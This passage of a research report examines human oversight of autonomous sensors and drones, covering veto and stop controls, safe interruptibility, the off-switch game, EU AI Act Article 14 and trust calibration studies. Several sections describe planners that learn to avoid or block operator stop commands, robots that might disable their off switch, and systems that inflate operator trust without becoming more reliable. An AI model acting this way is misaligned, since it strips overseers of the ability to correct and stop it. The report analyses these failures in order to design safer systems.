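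People may also answer strategically. In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (2020), 21 participants answered an optimizer's queries about a curve. They could see the curve, the optimizer's current estimate of it and the uncertainty around that estimate, and could steer the optimizer with answers that differed from the true values. They scored significantly higher than standard Bayesian optimization. The result shows that people can steer an optimizer they understand, but because the participants could see the true curve, it is little evidence of how much a scientist's partial knowledge would help. The steering resembles the false report that moved the HARPS drone out of a town. It can help an optimizer that treats every answer as sincere, but the optimizer's data will then include values that nobody measured.

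### How many interventions are best

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, compared seven levels of human involvement in a system that writes machine-learning papers, from the first idea to the final draft. The system is a research pipeline, not a sensor, but its 23 stages include choosing and running experiments and interpreting the results. It attempted the same ten topics at each level, and a paper needed a score of at least 5 out of 10 to be accepted.

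| Mode | Points of intervention | Valid papers | Accepted papers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None | 8 | 2 | 4.03 |
| Gate-Only | Three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5 | 5.03 |
| CoPilot | Six important decisions | 8 | 7 | 7.27 |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 3 | 4.86 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5 | 5.19 |
| Pre-Experiment | Three early decisions | 8 | 3 | 4.28 |
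| Post-Experiment | Three late decisions | 6 | 3 | 5.08 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a few well-placed interventions work better than either full autonomy or constant approval. For example, on one topic the fully automatic system compared eight methods and got zero for all of them. These results passed its automatic checks because they were real outputs, but they could not be used to answer the question. In CoPilot mode, the guidance included an instruction to check that the methods gave different results, and they did.

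The evidence for the ranking is thin. CoPilot leads Step-by-Step by only two accepted papers, a gap that chance would produce about 65% of the time. Luck also had a large effect on the scores. In another test, when Liu and colleagues kept the best of three runs on each topic instead of using single runs, Full-Auto's average rose by 1.6 points to 5.62. They also count the interventions inconsistently, giving six for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step in one place and 19 and 29 in another.

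The interventions were scripted rather than decided live by people, so they show which stages benefit from good advice, but not whether a person would notice the problem or give good advice after approving a dozen routine steps.

### Recording who decided what

Laboratories could learn more about interventions if their instruments recorded them during ordinary use. In the atomic force microscope archive that Kalinin and colleagues studied, for example, the saved files do not indicate whether a person, a script, an optimizer or an AI agent chose each measurement. The large amount of night and weekend work suggests automation, but Kalinin and colleagues could not confirm this from the files.

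The microscope's files preserved some of its history. Changes in calibration values pointed to 359 moments when someone might have replaced or recalibrated the probe. But the files left out failed operations, unsaved adjustments and the reasons for decisions, and about 80% of the records did not identify the material. Samples also arrived in blocks lasting weeks or months, so what looks like a new operating strategy may only reflect a new sample.

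These gaps make it hard to judge past interventions. If nobody saves rejected spectra, a later analyst cannot tell whether the scientist removed noise or an inconvenient result. If the records don't distinguish hand-picked points from the algorithm's choices, the analyst may credit the algorithm with the scientist's discovery or blame the scientist for the algorithm's mistakes.

Kalinin and colleagues propose keeping three synchronized records. A Sample Trace would follow the specimen, an Instrument Trace would follow the microscope and its settings, and a Decision Trace would record who or what chose each action and why. For the live test of ActiveQC, a Decision Trace would include each threshold the expert set, the spectra on screen at the time, and the points that the new threshold ruled out.

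## Pausing, vetoing and taking over the sensor

Rejecting a spectrum or excluding a region changes what an instrument measures next but leaves it running. Sometimes the operator has to block a measurement before it happens or stop the sensor. Five controls allow this, and they differ most in what happens if nobody uses them.

| Control | Who must act | By when | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
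| Approval before action | The operator, to permit the measurement | No deadline; the sensor waits | The measurement does not happen |
| Veto within a time window | The operator, to prevent the measurement | Before the window closes | The measurement goes ahead |
| Pause | The operator, once to suspend the plan and again to resume it | Before the step that the operator wants to prevent | The plan continues or, once paused, stays suspended |
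| Manual takeover | The operator, who then has to keep steering | Before the system meets a situation it cannot handle | The system carries on or falls back on a preset safe action |
| Full stop | Anyone with authority to press the button, or an automatic guard | Early enough for the sensor to halt before it does harm | The sensor keeps going |

An operator who must approve a plan before the sensor acts is in the loop, and can delay the mission by responding slowly. A veto window puts the operator on the loop instead, so the plan goes ahead if they don't object in time. The window also has to cover the delay on the link. If messages take three seconds each way, a ten-second window leaves the operator four seconds to read the plan and decide, which is too short for someone who needs 15 seconds to review it.

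If the operator of the four-cell search vetoes a look at cell 1, the belief and the objective don't change, so that look still has the highest expected gain and the planner proposes it again in the next cycle. The operator therefore has to be able to specify how long a veto lasts and whether it covers one look, the whole cell or every cell like it.

Distance can rule out most of these controls. While a Mars rover is out of contact, nobody can veto a target that its AEGIS software picks, so people can rely only on the limits they set beforehand.

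### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on undersea robots included a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down or recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person time to object before it acts. At levels 7 to 9 it acts without waiting for the person. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only if asked at level 8, and reports only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it acts without involving the person.

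Approval is therefore level 5 and a veto window is level 6. From level 7 up, the operator has no set time to object and relies on pausing, taking over or stopping the sensor. These three actions have no level of their own because they change the level during a mission. A takeover, for instance, lowers it to level 1.

A single level of automation is too coarse a description for most sensors. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It separates four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An inspection drone might analyze its images without human involvement, choose viewpoints subject to a veto, and switch on a laser only after approval. In an information-driven sensor some of these stages overlap, since flying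 to a new viewpoint is both an action and a way of acquiring information. A command to pause should therefore specify which functions it suspends.

Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. An operator who used to pick viewpoints and now holds a veto has to watch the system's choices and object in time. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he expected.

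### What a safe halt means for a sensor

A drone falls if it cuts its motors, unlike a desktop computer, which is usually safe to switch off. Designers have at least four options, each suited to a different danger.

| Halting action | When it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop emitting | A laser, sonar pulse or electron beam is causing the harm | The vehicle may need the same signal to avoid obstacles |
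| Hold position | The next movement is the danger | The battery drains, and a fixed-wing drone has to circle because it cannot hover |
| Return | The battery is low, or nobody is in contact | The way home may cross an area that the operator wanted to avoid |
| Keep tracking | Losing sight of a nearby aircraft would be dangerous | The sensor goes on collecting data that the operator may have wanted to end |

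A good halt often combines several of these. An electron microscope that stopped scanning with its beam on would keep exposing one spot, so it has to freeze the scan and block the beam. The right combination can change during a mission. A drone that is 8 minutes from home with 12 minutes of battery left can hold position for at most 4 minutes before it has to return.

Stopping also takes time. If the operator reacts in two seconds and the link adds half a second, a drone flying at 15 meters per second covers about 38 meters before it begins to brake. An automatic safeguard on board can avoid both delays, but only for dangers its designers foresaw.

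### Lost links and stale beliefs

If the link fails, the operator cannot approve, veto or stop anything. A sensor that waits for approval stays idle, but one with a veto window may take the measurement because no veto arrived. In a safer design, the sensor with a veto window measures only if it is still receiving a regular signal that confirms the operator is connected. The vehicle also needs a rule for what to do next, such as holding for two minutes and then returning.

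A pause can leave the belief out of date, because the target may keep moving while the sensor is paused. Suppose the sensor in the four-cell search has just returned a positive report from cell 1, and the operator pauses it for ten minutes. Each minute, the target has a 10% chance of moving to one of the other three cells, chosen at random.

| | Just before the pause | Ten minutes later |
|---|---|---|
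| Probability of cell 1 | 0.857 | 0.395 |
| Probability of cell 2 | 0.071 | 0.207 |
| Probability of cell 3 | 0.048 | 0.202 |
| Probability of cell 4 | 0.024 | 0.196 |
| Entropy | 0.80 bits | 1.93 bits |

If the software updates the belief to account for this movement, a negative report from cell 1 after the pause cuts that cell's probability to 0.07, and the sensor moves on to cell 2. If the software freezes the belief during the pause, the same report leaves cell 1 at 0.40, and the sensor wastes another look there. The motion model should therefore account for the time that passes during a pause.

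### Taking over and handing back

An operator who takes over a sensor needs to know its position, the current belief, the next planned steps, the remaining battery and the reason for the last few choices. In the building search by Crandall and colleagues, operators lost about 1.6 seconds on each robot they had not picked themselves, and those robots needed only routine help. An emergency on a vehicle that the operator has not watched for ten minutes could take much longer to understand.

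Handing control back raises the opposite problem. If the operator flew the drone by hand over cell 3 and saw nothing, the planner needs that result as an observation, or it may search cell 3 again. It also needs the reason for the takeover. If the operator took over to avoid a power line, the drone will head back toward it when it resumes its old plan, unless someone has added the line to the map.

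### How planning can conflict with interruption

A planner that expects interruptions can learn to avoid them. Suppose route A yields 5 bits of information, but there is a 40% chance that the operator will stop the drone after it has collected only 2. Route B yields 4 bits, and nobody can stop the drone there. Route A yields 3.8 bits on average, so a planner that maximizes expected information will choose route B.

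$$0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 2 = 3.8$$

The planner chooses route B, although no one has told it to avoid the operator. It would choose B whenever the chance of a stop on route A exceeded one in three.

That choice may be harmless, but the same calculation can lead to worse ones. Suppose the drone can also fly a version of route A behind a ridge that blocks the operator's radio. This route takes longer and yields only 4.5 bits, but no stop command can reach the drone, so the planner ranks it above both other routes. The planner treats the operator as a hazard like bad weather, and its objective doesn't account for the possibility that the operator may have a good reason to stop the drone.

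One remedy is to compensate the planner for what it loses when the operator stops the drone. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, trace this idea of "compensatory rewards" to a 2015 paper by Armstrong. A credit of 3 bits after each stop would make route A worth 5 bits whether or not the operator intervened. The credit has to be exact, because with 4 bits the drone would gain more from a stop than from finishing the route, and the planner would have a reason to provoke one.

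### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong study reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot earns nothing for those trips, so it learns to stay indoors even though its designers wanted the boxes brought in.

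Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behavior instead of an event in its surroundings:

$$\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi) = \theta_t I\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}} + (1 - \theta_t I)\,\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ is the interruption policy, such as holding position. $I$ is 1 when the operator presses the button and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the robot then obeys. The learned policy is safely interruptible if, as $\theta_t$ rises to 1 over time, the bias from interruptions fades and the robot comes to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

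Whether a system has this property depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the value of what follows:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}})$$

$Q(s', a')$ is the estimated value of action $a'$ in the next state $s'$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. For $a'$, Q-learning uses the best next action, even if an interruption prevented the robot from taking it, while Sarsa uses the action the robot took. Without discounting, Q-learning would value route A at 2 + 3 = 5 bits and choose it. Sarsa would average over the stops, value route A at 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8 bits and choose B. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also show that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its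 update replaces the action taken with one drawn from the uninterrupted policy.

The guarantee makes the drone's planning worse. A drone that ignores future stops picks route A and averages 3.8 bits instead of 4. It also misses ways to prepare for stops that no operator would object to. If the drone could fly route A backward, it would collect the 3-bit part first and average 4.2 bits, given a 40% chance of a stop halfway. But a planner that assumes no stops values both directions at 5 bits and has no reason to choose the backward one. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night, as an open problem, because the robot should plan around those without resisting them.

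A second drawback is that the stop button becomes less reliable. Interrupting a learning robot every time in some situations can keep it from ever finding out what it should do there, so in the proofs the robot ignores some commands. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the probability of ignoring a command is $c'/\log t$ at step $t$, with $c'$ between 0 and 1. If $c'$ is 1, the robot ignores 14% of commands at step 1,000 and 7% at step 1,000,000. Setting $c'$ to 0.1 cuts these figures to a tenth but gives the robot less experience of the situations in which people stop it. If a drone finishes learning before the mission, its stop button can work every time.

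The results for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume endless exploration and a finite set of states, each reachable from every other. A drone that has crashed does not meet these assumptions, because it cannot return to its earlier states. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker guarantee for a much wider class of deterministic environments, but for an idealized agent that no real computer could run. They do not know whether every learning method can be made safely interruptible. For teams of robots, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out a further difficulty, which is that interruptions can change the joint policy that a server learns for all the agents it controls.

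### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility assumes that the reward function is correct, so the robot learns nothing about its task from being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that is meant to do whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The person's use of the switch is evidence about what is best.

The robot moves first and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the person; it can switch itself off, which is worth 0; or it can announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off. The action's value to the person, $U_a$, may be positive or negative. The robot's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

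$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^H(U_a)\,U_a\big] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\, 0\}$$

$\pi^H(U_a)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U_a$. A rational person allows every action worth more than 0 and blocks every action worth less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be worth either more or less than 0.

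Suppose a drone's route is worth 5 to the operator if it is harmless and −10 if it disturbs an unmapped nesting colony. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

| Drone's belief that the route is harmless | Go ahead without asking | Wait for an operator who never errs | Wait for an operator who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.40 |
| 99% | 4.85 | 4.95 | 4.45 |

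At 80% confidence, the drone should wait for either operator, and would wait for any operator who errs less than a third of the time. At 99% confidence, it should bypass any operator who errs more than about 2% of the time. An overconfident system underestimates the value of the person's judgment, so it asks too few questions and is hard to stop.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this trade-off in a formula for a bell-shaped belief with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

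$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\dot{\pi}^H\big] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

$\dot{\pi}^H$ measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The case for waiting is stronger when the robot is more uncertain and when the person is more discerning. If the person presses the switch at random, $\dot{\pi}^H$ is zero and waiting brings no benefit. The planner in the two-route example treated the operator's presses as random in this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think a robot should always wait; for example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

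*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the person is at least roughly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) relaxes this assumption and has the person first communicate a preference, which the robot learns from. The robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational. If the person is less rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain, and it may disable the switch even then.

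In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grew with the number of available actions. This is a serious drawback for a sensor that compares hundreds of candidate measurements.

The game also has one round, and the switch is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather information itself and then decide. An information-driven sensor is built to gather information, so the drone could fly over the colony to check for nests and cause the disturbance that the operator would have prevented.

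If the operator does press the switch, the drone can update its belief as it would after any other report. If the prior probability that the route is harmless is 80% and the operator's error rate is 10%, a stop raises the probability that the route is harmful from 20% to 69%, so the planner should also avoid similar routes. This works only if the operator stopped the drone because of the route. If they stopped it to change the battery, or because they had little trust in the system, the update would be wrong. Asking for a one-word reason after each stop would help separate these cases.

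### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act deals with the operator's powers instead of the planner's incentives. Its rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act defines mainly by their intended purpose. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

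- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 does not generally require a human to approve each action beforehand or to have a window in which to veto it. It also does not define a safe state, so a drone's designer still has to choose whether the drone should hold position, land or return. According to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, systems should also guide the overseer on whether, when and how to intervene.

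The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a security camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

Similar sensors can be high-risk or not, depending on how they are used. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page counts surveillance towers and unmanned platforms as high-risk if they detect people so that border guards can respond, along with systems that track people at sea for interception. It excludes systems that only coordinate search and rescue or prevent collisions. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page likewise excludes drones that look for missing people in a forest without using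 biometric data. Article 14 would therefore not normally apply to the first drone search in this report, for a lost hiker, but it could apply to the same aircraft on border patrol. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, an AI system in critical infrastructure is high-risk if it serves as a safety component.

Vehicles and machines come under separate rules. The 2026 amending regulation on EUR-Lex moves machinery to a list of products to which Article 14 does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. When the Commission adopts detailed rules for AI safety components in aviation, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account.

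Article 14 does not yet apply. Under the amending regulation, it takes effect on December 2, 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics and border control, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A border agency could therefore use an unmodified surveillance tower from before December 2027 until August 2030 without Article 14 requiring a way to stop it.

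## Trust in the system and what the interface should show

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people overseeing a system should watch for their own over-reliance on it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call such over-reliance misuse, and use disuse for people's rejection of automation that would have helped them. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

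### Calibrated trust

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a system will help people reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behavior, and trust is only one of its causes. An operator may trust a planner but not use it because it takes too long to start. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Operators over-trust a system when they expect more than it can do, and distrust it when they expect less.

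An operator's trust can be right on average but wrong in a particular case. Suppose a drone's camera detects a hiker in cell 1 of the four-cell search with probability 0.9 if the cell is open but only 0.6 if it is wooded. After a negative report, the probability that the hiker is in cell 1 falls from 0.40 to 0.07 if the cell is open, but only to 0.23 if it is wooded. An operator who trusts both reports equally will give up on the wooded cell too soon. Lee and See call the ability to make such distinctions specificity. They also describe resolution, which is how much trust changes when the system's abilities change.

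### Why good sensing can look bad

People tend to judge a machine by its visible results. Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024), in *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, had 65 people direct a robot arm in a simulated space station and move a slider whenever they wanted to show how much they trusted it. The timing of their ratings depended mainly on the robot's progress through the task, and afterwards they said they had based their trust on its performance or the outcome. A mistake is obvious when an arm puts a block in the wrong place, but a search seldom provides such clear evidence.

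In the four-cell search, the information-driven planner takes the best first look, which has a 42% chance of a positive report and a 58% chance of finding nothing. A planner that picked its first cell at random would get a positive report 30% of the time. An operator who saw only the first report from each search would need to watch about 120 searches to tell the two planners apart reliably. Some of the positive reports would also be false alarms.

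The route can be just as misleading. A second look at cell 1 right after a positive report and the HARPS drone's detours to cut off escape routes may both seem like a waste of time. An operator who cannot see the reason for such a move may override a good decision, or may get used to strange behavior and miss a real fault.

### The priming study

Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015), in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, tested whether changing people's trust before a mission would improve their performance. They used the OPS-USERS test bed, where operators can improve on the planner by stepping in.

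According to Clare's thesis, the participants were 48 students and researchers. After training, 16 read six favorable comments from earlier users, 16 read six unfavorable ones, and 16 read none. The Psychologist's *In search of the optimum level of trust between human and machine* (2015) quotes one favorable comment, "The system is easy to use and intuitive to work with," and one unfavorable comment, "I did not always understand decisions made by the automated scheduler." All participants then flew two 20-minute missions and rated their trust in the planner every two minutes.

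The favorable comments raised trust. During the missions, people who had read them rated their trust 15% higher than people who had read nothing and 24% higher than people who had read the unfavorable comments. The unfavorable comments did not significantly lower trust compared with reading nothing. On a longer questionnaire at the end of the experiment, the three groups did not differ significantly.

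Across all 48 people, the comments made no difference to the area the vehicles searched. The roughly 10% improvement that Clare, Cummings and Repenning report applies only to the 18 people who played video games at least weekly. Gamers who read the unfavorable comments covered 66.0% of the area on average, compared with 59.6% for gamers who read the favorable ones. The first group also replanned more often and created more search tasks.

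Those averages come from only five and six people. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), even though the test counted each person's two missions separately. Clare had predicted a benefit for everyone and examined the gamers more closely after seeing the results. The evidence that the gamers over-trusted the planner is also mixed. They began with higher trust than the others, but their ratings later fell to the same level, and frequent gaming was not related overall to the area covered.

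The unfavorable comments may also have done harm. In 14 missions, an operator destroyed a friendly target or attacked when the rules forbade it. Operators who had read the unfavorable comments flew 11 of these. That was about a third of their missions, compared with 5% of everyone else's. They were also slower to answer two of the chat messages, so Clare suspects they had less attention to spare and missed or misunderstood the rules.

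A comparison of the 17 best and 15 worst missions, judged by area covered, somewhat supports the idea that early trust matters. Operators' trust started fairly low and stayed there in the best missions, but in the worst it started higher and then fell, perhaps too late to change the result. However, the operators may have differed in other ways, such as skill.

### Estimating trust from behavior

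Asking operators about their trust every two minutes interrupts them, so some researchers treat trust as a hidden state, like the position of a target. The system estimates the operator's trust and updates the estimate based on what happens and what the operator does.

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, built such a model for a simulated robot that collects objects from shelves. The robot can try to pick up an object or ask its supervisor to do it by remote control. If the robot tries, the supervisor can let it continue or interrupt and take over. The robot succeeds with 97% of easy objects and 75% of hard ones, which have obstacles in the way.

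The researchers recruited 39 students, left out six who were inattentive or did not follow instructions, and fitted a model with two levels of trust, high and low. It put the chance that a supervisor started with high trust at 0.82. Supervisors nearly always let the robot try easy objects. With hard ones, they let it try 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% of the time when it was low. The model also estimated how each event changed their trust:

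| Event | Chance that low trust becomes high | Chance that high trust becomes low |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds with an easy object | 0 | 0 |
| Robot fails with an easy object | 0 | 0.71 |
| Robot asks for help with an easy object | 0 | 0 |
| Robot succeeds with a hard object | 0.64 | 0 |
| Robot fails with a hard object | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Robot asks for help with a hard object | 0.13 | 0 |

According to these figures, routine successes do not repair trust. The robot may repair trust by asking for help with a hard object, perhaps because this makes it seem cautious. The estimated effect is 0.13 with an uncertainty of 0.17, so the true effect could be zero.

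An interruption is strong evidence of low trust. If the chance of high trust is 0.82 and the supervisor interrupts an attempt at a hard object, Bayes' rule lowers that chance to 0.32. The robot uses a simpler update that counts the interruption as a bad experience, like a failure, and lowers the estimate to 0.57.

The model's estimate of the chance of high trust broadly agreed with people's own ratings of their trust on a scale from 0 to 10, rising as the ratings rose. But the fitted curve rose only from 0.81 at a rating of 5 to 0.88 at a rating of 10. In Lee and See's terms, the estimate has poor resolution, because it barely distinguishes moderate trust from complete trust.

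A supervisor's behavior can also change for reasons other than trust. If a supervisor stops interrupting because another task needs attention, the model's estimate of their trust will rise. A system that responds by asking for less help will ask its busiest supervisors for the least.

### A robot that takes trust into account

Mangalindan and colleagues used the model to decide when the robot should ask for help. The team gained 3 points when the robot succeeded, lost 4 when it failed, gained 1 when it asked for help, and gained none when the supervisor interrupted. The best policy was never to ask for help with easy objects, and to ask for help with hard ones unless the probability that the supervisor's trust was high was above about 0.73.

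The immediate payoffs alone explain that threshold, so the robot would use it even if asking had no effect on future trust. An attempt at a hard object is worth 1.25 points on average if the supervisor doesn't interrupt. Allowing for interruptions, it is worth 1.18 points with a trusting supervisor and 0.54 with a distrustful one. Asking is always worth 1 point, so trying and asking are equally good when the chance of high trust is 0.73.

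In a second experiment, 18 people each worked with this policy and with one that did not account for trust. The latter never asked for help, because its estimated average score for attempting a hard object was 1.02 points, just above the 1 point for asking.

| | Policy that used trust | Policy that ignored trust |
|---|---|---|
| Median score | 84 | 69 |
| Average trust in the survey afterwards | 50.7 | 44.9 |

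Both differences were statistically significant. Average trust before the experiment was 44. But the comparison does not separate the benefit of tracking trust from the benefit of simply asking for help. Testing a third policy that always asked about hard objects would have helped separate the two. Luck may also have widened the gap in scores. With these success rates, a robot that never asked for help would average only about 81 points, even if its supervisor never interrupted it.

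### Losing trust faster than gaining it

In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) tested a model that allows for trust to be lost faster than it is gained, as people often say it is, but does not assume this. In their study, 51 people supervised a group of simulated robots that searched a 50-by-50-kilometer area for 30 survivors. The supervisors chose how far the robots spread out. A wide formation searched faster, but a narrow one was better at confirming survivors. The supervisors reported changes in their trust in steps of five percentage points.

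The model predicts trust $T$ at the next moment from current trust and recent performance $P$:

$$T_{k+1} = A\,T_k + B\,P_k + G$$

$A$ is the share of trust that carries over, $B$ is the effect of performance, and $G$ is a constant. All three can differ depending on whether the robots do better or worse than expected. By this measure, about 33% of people lost trust faster than they gained it, 59% showed no clear difference, and 8% gained it faster than they lost it.

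The descriptions of these groups may not be quite accurate, because Williams and colleagues sorted people only by their values of $A$. In the model fitted to the 33%, $B$ is negative, so finding survivors lowers predicted trust. These people's trust may have had little to do with the robots' performance.

The model also measures performance by how many survivors the robots have found recently compared with their longer-run rate. Ruling out an empty valley therefore counts as poor performance, even if searching it was the right decision. Supervisors may react this way, but a system built on this model could pass up useful looks for ones more likely to find somebody quickly.

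### Raising trust without deserving it

A system that can estimate trust can also try to influence it. Williams and colleagues plan to have the robots' software do both, guiding a supervisor's trust toward an "appropriate equilibrium". But the system might raise trust without becoming more reliable. In the priming study, just six favorable comments raised trust in a planner that worked the same way for everyone.

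In Mangalindan and colleagues' second experiment, the robot's success rate with hard objects was 75% under both policies, but people trusted it more under the policy that took their trust into account. Some of this trust was deserved, because the robot left some difficult objects to the supervisor. But it asked for help when the supervisor's trust was low, not when it was unsure of its own abilities. The risk of failure was the same whether or not the supervisor trusted the robot, so a supervisor who over-trusted it would get the fewest warnings despite facing the same risk.

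This did little harm in the experiment, because the scoring favored letting the robot try whenever its chance of success was above 57%. Suppose the robot succeeded with only half of the hard objects, but its model still assumed 75%. Each uninterrupted attempt would then lower the score by half a point on average, so supervisors would be right to interrupt. The robot would treat these interruptions as a lack of trust to be repaired, and would continue to act alone whenever its estimate of trust was high.

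One safeguard is to base the target level of trust on an independent record of the system's reliability. Another is to use the estimate of the operator's trust only to decide when to show more evidence. The interface could draw attention to recent errors if the operator seems too trusting, or show a record of accurate predictions if the operator seems too distrustful. In both cases, the complete record should be available so that the system cannot limit the operator to evidence in its favor.

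### What the interface can show

The situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model divides the information a system can show into three levels. The first covers what the system is doing and plans to do, the second adds its reasoning, and the third adds its predictions and uncertainty. An information-driven sensor already calculates most of this information. The table gives examples from the four-cell search, just before the first look.

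| Element | What the operator might see | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Belief map | Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 | Leaving a gap in the system's knowledge uncorrected |
| Reason for the next look | "Cell 1 is the most likely location" | Letting the system pursue the wrong goal |
| Predicted gain | 0.51 bits, with a 42% chance of a positive report | Treating an empty look as a malfunction |
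| Rejected alternatives | Cell 2, with a gain of 0.46 bits | Assuming that the choice was clear-cut |
| History | Earlier predictions next to the actual results | Continuing to rely on a faulty model |
| Confidence | The camera detects 90% of targets in the open and 60% under trees | Trusting every report equally |

A belief map lets operators see when the system is missing information they have. In HARPS, operators could see the map in every condition, so the study does not show how much it helped. The map also increases the risk of counting the same evidence twice.

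Operators want reasons for the planner's decisions, including one in Clare and colleagues' earlier experiment who felt the need to "trick" it. Clare concludes from operators' comments in the priming study that designers should make the system explain its decisions instead of training people in how it works. One way is to let operators change the objective and immediately see how the plan changes. Clare says this increased trust because operators could infer some of the planner's reasons, but operators' comments are weak evidence that it improved their decisions.

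The comparison screen in OPS-USERS shows both the predicted gain and an alternative, but all the operators had that screen, so the experiments did not test whether it helped. For a sensor, the difference between the best look and the next best may be more useful than either score. Replacing cell 1 with cell 2 lowers the expected information by only 0.05 bits, so an operator with even a modest reason to prefer cell 2 should feel free to choose it.

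An experiment can test whether such displays improve decisions only if it includes bad recommendations. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, operators direct several unmanned vehicles with help from an agent that recommends a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Each operator works with three levels of transparency, and the agent is sometimes wrong.

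Researchers should report operators' acceptance of good and bad plans separately, because the number of correct decisions can rise even when operators accept more bad plans. Suppose an agent's plan is right in 60 of 100 missions, and operators accept 70% of its plans whether they are right or wrong. They will make the correct decision 54 times and accept 28 bad plans. A display that only makes them more confident might raise acceptance to 90% for all plans. Correct decisions would rise to 58, but accepted bad plans would rise to 36. A display that raised acceptance to 90% for good plans and lowered it to 30% for bad ones would produce 82 correct decisions.

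Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, also mixed good and bad recommendations. In a simulated search after a tornado, 28 people used four or eight drones to find survivors and bring them supplies. The system suggested routes, switching between good and poor ones every three minutes without warning. Poor routes might cross a no-fly zone or leave the search area. People could click on a suggestion to see the route before accepting or rejecting it.

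When people reported high trust in the system, they more often behaved as though they trusted it. They also did significantly worse in the missions with more drones and a larger area. An operator with eight drones may not have time to check every route, so a display that requires a click may go unused when the operator most needs it.

### Showing past performance

Clare's priming study also tested a display of past performance. A graph showed how much of the area the vehicles had searched so far, next to a line that participants believed was the average of earlier users. For half of the participants, the line was based on the best earlier users and ended at 76.6% of the area, while for the others it was based on the worst and ended at 53.2%.

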